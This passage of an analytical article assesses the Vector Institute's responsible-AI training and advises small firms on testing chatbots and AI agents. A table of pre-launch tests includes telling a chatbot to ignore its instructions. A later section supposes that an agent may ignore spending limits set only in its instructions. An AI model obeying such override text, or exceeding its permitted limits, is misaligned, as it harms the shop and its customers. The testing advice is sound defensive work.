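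Akinli Kocak gave Toronto Global a figure of more than 50,000 hours a year, in line with the 2024–25 total. The total later rose to 94,000 hours, but the number of people trained barely changed, so the average rose from about 9 hours per person to almost 18. Either people took nearly twice as much training or Vector changed what it counts. Vector did change its wording. The later figure covers events and workshops for a network of "partner companies and institutions", which may be a wider group than sponsors. Vector doesn't explain how it counted the hours in either year, so the two totals don't establish that its work with sponsors almost doubled.

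Vector is almost certainly counting hours of attendance, since 94,000 hours of teaching would take 47 people working full-time for a year. A two-hour talk to 200 people would then count as 400 hours, whether or not they all paid attention.

All of these figures measure activity. To find out whether the training makes AI safer, Vector would have to check whether trained teams then test their systems' error rates on different groups of people before launch, and whether they ever delay or cancel a launch because of the results. Counting reported incidents would be misleading, because a well-trained team may notice and report more of them.

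A fairer test would use a waiting list. Suppose 40 company teams sign up for a bootcamp. Vector picks 20 at random to attend in spring, and the other 20 wait until fall. In summer, an outside examiner tests all 40 teams' systems on the same difficult cases and counts the harmful errors. If the spring group's systems make clearly fewer, the training probably helped. Companies might object to an outsider testing their products, but Vector could start with the prototypes.

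### What sponsors and outsiders think

The testimonials in Vector's annual reports are warm and mostly about skills, speed and hiring. A Unilever manager credits an intern found through Vector with improving forecasting accuracy by 13%. The pension fund OMERS has sent more than 100 employees to Vector's sessions and found that the guidance helped it avoid common problems. In *Amplify business outcomes. Accelerate AI impact*, a Vector Institute pitch to potential sponsors, Vector executive Cameron Schuler claims that companies did six months of work in six weeks, but he doesn't name a company or explain the basis for the six-month estimate. The same page credits Vector with helping Canadian Tire adopt generative AI safely, again without describing a test. Vector chose which customers to quote, and none of the large companies reports a measured reduction in harm.

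Balakrishnan, who spoke to more than a dozen people over 15 months, heard harsher views. Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer unrelated to Geoffrey Hinton, called Vector "essentially a Canadian-funded skunkworks" for foreign technology companies. His analysis of patent filings by Vector's researchers suggested to him that Vector had no impact on commercialization. Vector replied that sponsors get no rights to its inventions, and that it had never had sponsorship agreements with many of the companies he named. That answers the charge about ownership, but it doesn't fully settle who benefits, since a foreign company can gain a great deal by hiring people who trained at Vector.

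When Balakrishnan asked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, whether Canadian companies had become better at AI, Vector's chair, Ed Clark, said, "We're not there yet." Nihar Dalmia of Deloitte, a Vector sponsor that also sells AI advice, thought research institutes could not solve the problem alone, because companies also need people who understand ethics, process improvement and organizational change. Akinli Kocak similarly calls for engineers to work alongside lawyers and sociologists.

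*Toronto's AI Advantage* (Wolfe, Bhada and Vinodrai, 2026), a more recent assessment from the University of Toronto's Munk School, draws on 44 interviews and concludes that Vector and the university together do more for the city's AI industry than either could alone. The university helped found Vector, so the school is not entirely an outsider. The report describes Vector as a talent pipeline and a "quality filter" that speeds up hiring. But one large, established company told the researchers that it does no joint research with Vector and considers it peripheral to its daily operations. The researchers suggest that Vector may matter more to young companies that need AI talent. This is only one company's view, but large companies provide most of the sponsorship money.

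Wolfe and colleagues also found that Toronto's AI firms struggle to find customers at home, partly because large Canadian institutions are wary of the risks. If so, Vector has a commercial reason to find out whether its training makes AI safer, because a cautious bank or hospital would learn more from the answer than from how many hours its staff spent in workshops.

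## Safer use of language models, especially in small firms

In February 2024 Akinli Kocak was one of 12 organizers of the Responsible Language Models workshop, a one-day event at a large AI conference in Vancouver. The organizers invited papers on topics including bias, privacy, hallucination and ways for a model to express uncertainty. They accepted 21 of the 40 papers submitted, according to Gormely's *Standardized protocols are key to the responsible deployment of language models* (2024). Registered attendance was 68, according to AIhub's *#AAAI2024 workshops round-up 4* (2024).

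The workshop's main practical message came from a panel with members from Roche, Google Cloud, Microsoft Research, Borealis AI and Michigan State University. The panelists called for policies that would establish standardized protocols for language models before deployment, and warned that without them, unintended consequences could undermine public trust in AI. The call was not Akinli Kocak's, since she was neither a panelist nor the moderator, but as an organizer she presumably agreed with it. The panel's consensus is less striking because the organizers' ReLM workshop page had already listed advocating such policies as an objective.

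### What a protocol would contain

Neither account of the panel describes what such a protocol contains, but the workshop's topics serve as a first draft. For example, a hypothetical furniture shop with 12 employees might want a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and returns.

| Workshop topic | A possible test before launch |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and uncertainty | Ask about products the shop doesn't sell and count the invented answers |
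| Bias and fairness | Ask the same questions in fluent and in broken English and compare the answers |
| Privacy and security | Try to get another customer's address |
| Robustness | Misspell words, change the subject halfway, tell the chatbot to ignore its instructions |
| Explainability | Check that each answer points to the shop policy behind it |
| Governance | Name the person who can switch the chatbot off |

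Standardizing these tests is harder than listing them. If two suppliers each write their own questions and define failure their own way, both can report 99% success and the shop still cannot tell which chatbot is better. The questions also have to suit the trade. At the workshop, Balaraman Ravindran presented a score that combines accuracy and fairness on legal tasks in India, but it would be no use to a shop that sells sofas.

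The best-known standards in 2026 cover how organizations manage AI in general. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a US standards agency, organizes the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and a company can seek certification under it. Both date from 2023, so the panelists were presumably asking for something more specific. A certificate shows that the shop's supplier manages AI in an orderly way, but the chatbot may still get the returns policy wrong. In the Vector paper *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations*, Joshi, Hassani and colleagues (2025) found that most existing frameworks lack specific guidance on the risks of generative AI and that the risks of buying AI from suppliers remain unresolved.

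Independent tests of models come closer to what the panel wanted. One such test, MedSafe-Dx, checks whether models recognize medical cases that they should escalate. According to Techcouver (2026), every model in the original evaluation missed at least some of these cases. Cortico, the company behind the test, now compares 12 models from six AI labs on a public leaderboard. Buyers can use the test to rank models, but it doesn't set a pass mark, and Cortico stresses that the cases are simulated and that a good score isn't evidence that a model is ready for use.

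### Advice for small firms

At the Collision technology conference in 2023, Vector held a session for small and medium-sized businesses (in Canada, those with fewer than 500 employees). Akinli Kocak does not appear in Gormely's (2023) account of the session, *How SMBs can manage the opportunities and risks of deploying AI*. Deval Pandya, then Vector's vice president of AI engineering, led the session and speculated that one of the biggest risks for such firms could be failing to adopt AI. The panelists agreed that rushing was also dangerous, since it could lead to safety and fairness problems that cost a company money and damage its reputation.

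These two risks affect different people. A shop that ignores AI may lose business to a competitor, but that is the owner's risk to take. If the shop launches a bad chatbot, customers can lose money too. For example, a customer might throw away a sofa's packaging because the chatbot wrongly told her she could return the sofa without it.

James Stewart, whose company TrojAI sells protection for AI systems, said some firms ban tools like ChatGPT while others encourage staff to experiment. He favored neither approach and thought firms should reduce possible harm by measuring a model's bias, fairness, interpretability, explainability, robustness, security and privacy. Measurement is better than a ban, which employees can evade on their own phones, and better than letting staff experiment without checks. But a 12-person furniture shop is unlikely to have anyone who can measure all seven properties,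 and several of them have no agreed unit.

Stewart and his fellow panelists Sheila McIlraith and Mardi Witzel all wanted guardrails but disagreed about whether policy makers, regulators, AI developers or the companies using the technology should build them. Gormely does not record which panelist favored which group. The disagreement matters more to a small firm than to a bank, because the owner has to set any limits that developers or regulators don't. A developer can make a model harder to trick for all its customers at once, but only the shop can supply facts about its own business, such as that it doesn't deliver on Sundays.

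The 2025 paper by Joshi and colleagues gives separate advice for firms of different sizes. It draws on weekly discussions with industry experts. In the acknowledgements, Joshi and colleagues thank a "Sedef Kocak", presumably Akinli Kocak, but don't specify which ideas were hers.

| | Large organizations | Small and medium-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Separate layers for setting policy, carrying it out and running the systems | Fewer layers, with a few core policies and working practices |
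| Priorities | Many areas at once, the riskiest first | Data integrity, ethical practice, basic compliance |
| Tools | Automated monitoring, bias detection | Checklists, data templates, ethics training |
| Checking | Regular audits and outside oversight | Formal risk management and advanced monitoring later, as use grows |

This is realistic about money and staff, but headcount is a poor guide to how much harm a firm can do. A start-up with ten employees may sell software that talks to thousands of patients, and it needs formal risk management before any patient uses the product, while a large retailer that uses AI to suggest names for paint colors hardly needs any. Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues propose better criteria for deciding how closely to examine a system, including how it affects people's lives, how often people use it and how heavily its field is regulated. A small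 firm should apply those criteria first and use the column for its size only if the stakes are low.

### Who uses AI, and who gets help

Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, about triple the 6.1% in 2024.

| | 1 to 4 employees | 100 or more |
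|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 19.9% | 27.8% |
| Consider AI not relevant to the business | 41.4% | 21.3% |
| Cite cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier | 11.6% | 30.0% |
| *Among businesses using AI:* | | |
| Trained existing employees | 24.0% | 68.1% |
| Hired people with AI skills | 8.2% | 32.8% |
| Used outside consultants or vendors | 10.7% | 30.2% |

Vector's chief executive, Glenda Crisp, writes in the latest annual report that small and mid-sized businesses have been slower to adopt AI than larger ones. The survey supports her, although the very smallest firms are not the furthest behind. Both groups in the table are above the national average of 19.2%, so some firms with 5 to 99 employees must be below it.

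CFIB (2026), a small-business association, reports a much higher figure than Statistics Canada. It found that nearly 45% of businesses use generative AI, and that use rises sharply with firm size. CFIB counts any use in a firm's operations, which would include an owner drafting emails with ChatGPT, while Statistics Canada asks about use in producing goods and delivering services.

Small businesses are much further behind large ones in preparing for AI than in using it. Large businesses are 1.4 times as likely as the smallest to use AI, but among businesses that use it, the large ones are almost three times as likely to have trained their employees and four times as likely to have hired someone who knows the subject. Part of the difference is that a business of one has no employees to train. The smallest firms also worry less about privacy and security, perhaps because they hold less sensitive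 data or haven't thought about the issue.

Vector's programs for smaller companies mostly help those that build AI. Bias in AI, a federally funded five-week course, started in 2021. Eighteen people from six companies attended in 2022, according to Woods (2022), in *Bias in AI Program*. They trained text and image models, looked for bias and tried to reduce it. One company, Armilla, tested whether promotions in a personnel dataset were fair to men and women. Armilla sells quality checks for AI, and the other company Woods profiles, EthicalAI, gives advice on using AI responsibly, so neither was a typical small business. The course was open only to technical staff who had already built neural networks, according to Vector Institute's *Unlock responsible AI solutions*, and applications are now closed.

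FastLane, Vector's program for start-ups, is far larger, with more than 294 active companies in March 2026. Its success stories are about products and revenue. One company, PAVE, reads odometers and vehicle identification numbers from photographs, and the Vector Institute says new models improved its accuracy "by 98 per cent" across 100,000 monthly readings. The figure is ambiguous, but if it means that 98% of readings are correct, 2,000 a month are wrong.

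Vector offers less to firms that only use AI. Its Machine Learning Associates program places recent graduates in small businesses to work on a specific project. Kathryn Hume, who now runs AI engineering at Vector, describes the program in Bell's *Adoption by midsized business will be AI’s biggest economic impact in Canada*. In the same article, she recommends training existing staff and trying tools in a sandbox, a copy of the firm's systems where mistakes do no damage. A graduate could be a real help to the furniture shop, at least until the project ends. The shortage extends beyond Vector. Tech Policy Press' *Why Small Businesses Must Not Get Left Behind in the AI Boom* argues that much of the free training available does not help small businesses buy and introduce AI safely.

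### MedMe Health's test calls

The best example of testing by a smaller company is MedMe Health, which was developing AI voice agents to make and answer phone calls for community pharmacies. It was one of three companies that joined HealthSpark for 2025–26, a Vector program for health start-ups that has $3.5 million in federal money. MedMe wanted to know whether the agents might give medical advice by accident, mishandle private information or fail to understand patients with different accents and speech patterns. With Vector's help, it built stress tests, which the Vector Institute says enabled it to fix safety and fairness problems before launch.

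Each of these risks needs a different kind of test call. A tester might ask whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure pills, and the agent should pass the question to a pharmacist. It shouldn't pass on every question, though, because then it would save the pharmacist little work. Cortico's test involves the same trade-off, and Techcouver notes that clinicians eventually ignore excessive warnings. For privacy, a tester could pose as a patient's husband and ask what she picked up on Tuesday. Outgoing calls also put privacy at risk, since someone other than the patient may answer and hear the name of the drug. For accents, the company would have people with different accents make the same requests and compare how often the agent completes them correctly.

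MedMe's head of product, Ramin Shokrizadeh, says the program gave the company assurance that its agents are "accessible and equitable to all patients across Canada". Showing that would take a great deal of testing, and Vector does not publish the number of calls, the failure rates or the standard for passing.

As an illustration, with numbers that are not MedMe's, suppose a company makes 300 test calls that represent real calls well, and the agent fails in none. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

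0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that. At 1%, 10,000 calls would include 100 failures. MedMe's existing software is in use at more than 3,500 pharmacies, according to Digital Supercluster's *Innovative holographic AI assistants enhancing pharmacy services for better customer interaction*. If all of them switched the agent on and it handled three calls a day at each, they would pass 10,000 calls on the first day.

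The result is weaker still for any one group of patients. If the 300 calls cover ten accents equally, each accent gets 30, and 30 calls without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. To lower the upper limit on the overall failure rate to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 calls without a failure. It would also need new calls after every repair, because an agent adjusted to pass the old calls may still fail on similar ones.

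Even so, 300 calls are still useful. If the agent gives medical advice in one call out of 20, the company will almost certainly find out. MedMe at least asked the right questions before launch, as Akinli Kocak recommends and the testing stage of Vector's playbook requires.

### Guessing and acting

Much of Vector's advice dates from 2023 to 2025. Models now answer far more factual questions correctly, but some still guess instead of declining to answer. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, the "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A model can keep this rate low by declining to answer. In fall 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got the largest shares of questions right, according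 to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but a model's accuracy doesn't show how often it guesses.

A firm that picks the most knowledgeable model may get more false answers. Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of 5.2, had the highest accuracy on the AA-Omniscience page, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and left most of the rest unanswered. Carbon looks better for a pharmacy line, where "I'll ask the pharmacist" is a perfectly good answer, but the difference hardly matters for brainstorming slogans. A chatbot that looks answers up in a shop's own policies should also make fewer errors than these scores suggest, but its tendency to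 guess will still matter when a customer asks something the policies don't cover.

Checking answers is also no longer enough, because many systems now take actions. An agent connected to the furniture shop's order system could issue a refund, change a delivery address or cancel an order. The shorter web version of the 2025 paper, also called *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani, Gandhi and Hartman, 2025), includes access controls among the steps at deployment. For an agent, these controls should cover what it can access as well as who can use it.

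The shop could let the agent read orders but not change them. If it wants automatic refunds, it could allow up to $50 each and $500 a day, and send anything larger to a person. The order system or payment provider has to enforce those limits, since an agent may misread or ignore a limit that appears only in its instructions. After 300 clean tests, the agent might still mishandle one refund in a hundred, but a working daily cap keeps its refunds to $500 a day no matter how many it gets wrong.

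### What a firm can do without specialists

In a workshop at a Vector summit in October 2023, Armilla co-founder Dan Adamson recommended an inventory of AI tools, training for the people who use them, clear responsibilities, and rules with suppliers about data and liability (Temple, 2024, *Vector Institute hosts first-of-its-kind Generative AI Leadership Summit*). A small firm can do some of this faster than a bank can, because the owner doesn't need a committee. Most of it takes no technical skill, although measuring a model does.

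| Step | What the shop can do | What depends on the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use AI | All of it; a clear returns page may be enough | Nothing |
| Test the answers | Put 100 questions from old customer emails to the chatbot and check every answer | Large-scale tests for bias, security and rare errors |
| Protect customer data | Keep a list of tools and tell staff what not to paste into them | Where the data goes, and whether anyone trains a model on it |
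| Limit what an agent can do | Choose the lowest permissions that work | Offering such settings and enforcing them |
| Watch for problems | Have one named person read a sample of conversations every week | Keeping logs, and giving notice before changing the model |
| Handle failures | Keep a phone number that reaches a person | Fixing the fault, and paying for the damage if the contract says so |

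The person who reads the conversations needs some preparation. At a Vector roundtable in August 2023, one participant said reviewers need special training to catch errors that look convincing (Vector Institute, *Generative AI for Enterprise*, 2023). In a furniture shop, the best reviewer is probably whoever has handled returns the longest.

The right-hand column is harder for small firms. A panelist at the same roundtable wanted suppliers to demonstrate their controls, for instance by letting a third party audit their algorithms and giving clients the results. Joshi and colleagues recommend that buyers investigate suppliers, write accountability into contracts and keep monitoring. A bank can insist on all of this, but a shop paying $40 a month will get the standard terms and, if it asks for an audit, may get only general documentation.

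The shop can choose a different supplier if it can tell which one is better. Standardized tests would help small firms most with this choice. If every supplier of customer-service chatbots had to publish its error rate on the same independent test, the owner could compare them in ten minutes, as she compares energy labels on refrigerators, without learning how to measure a language model.
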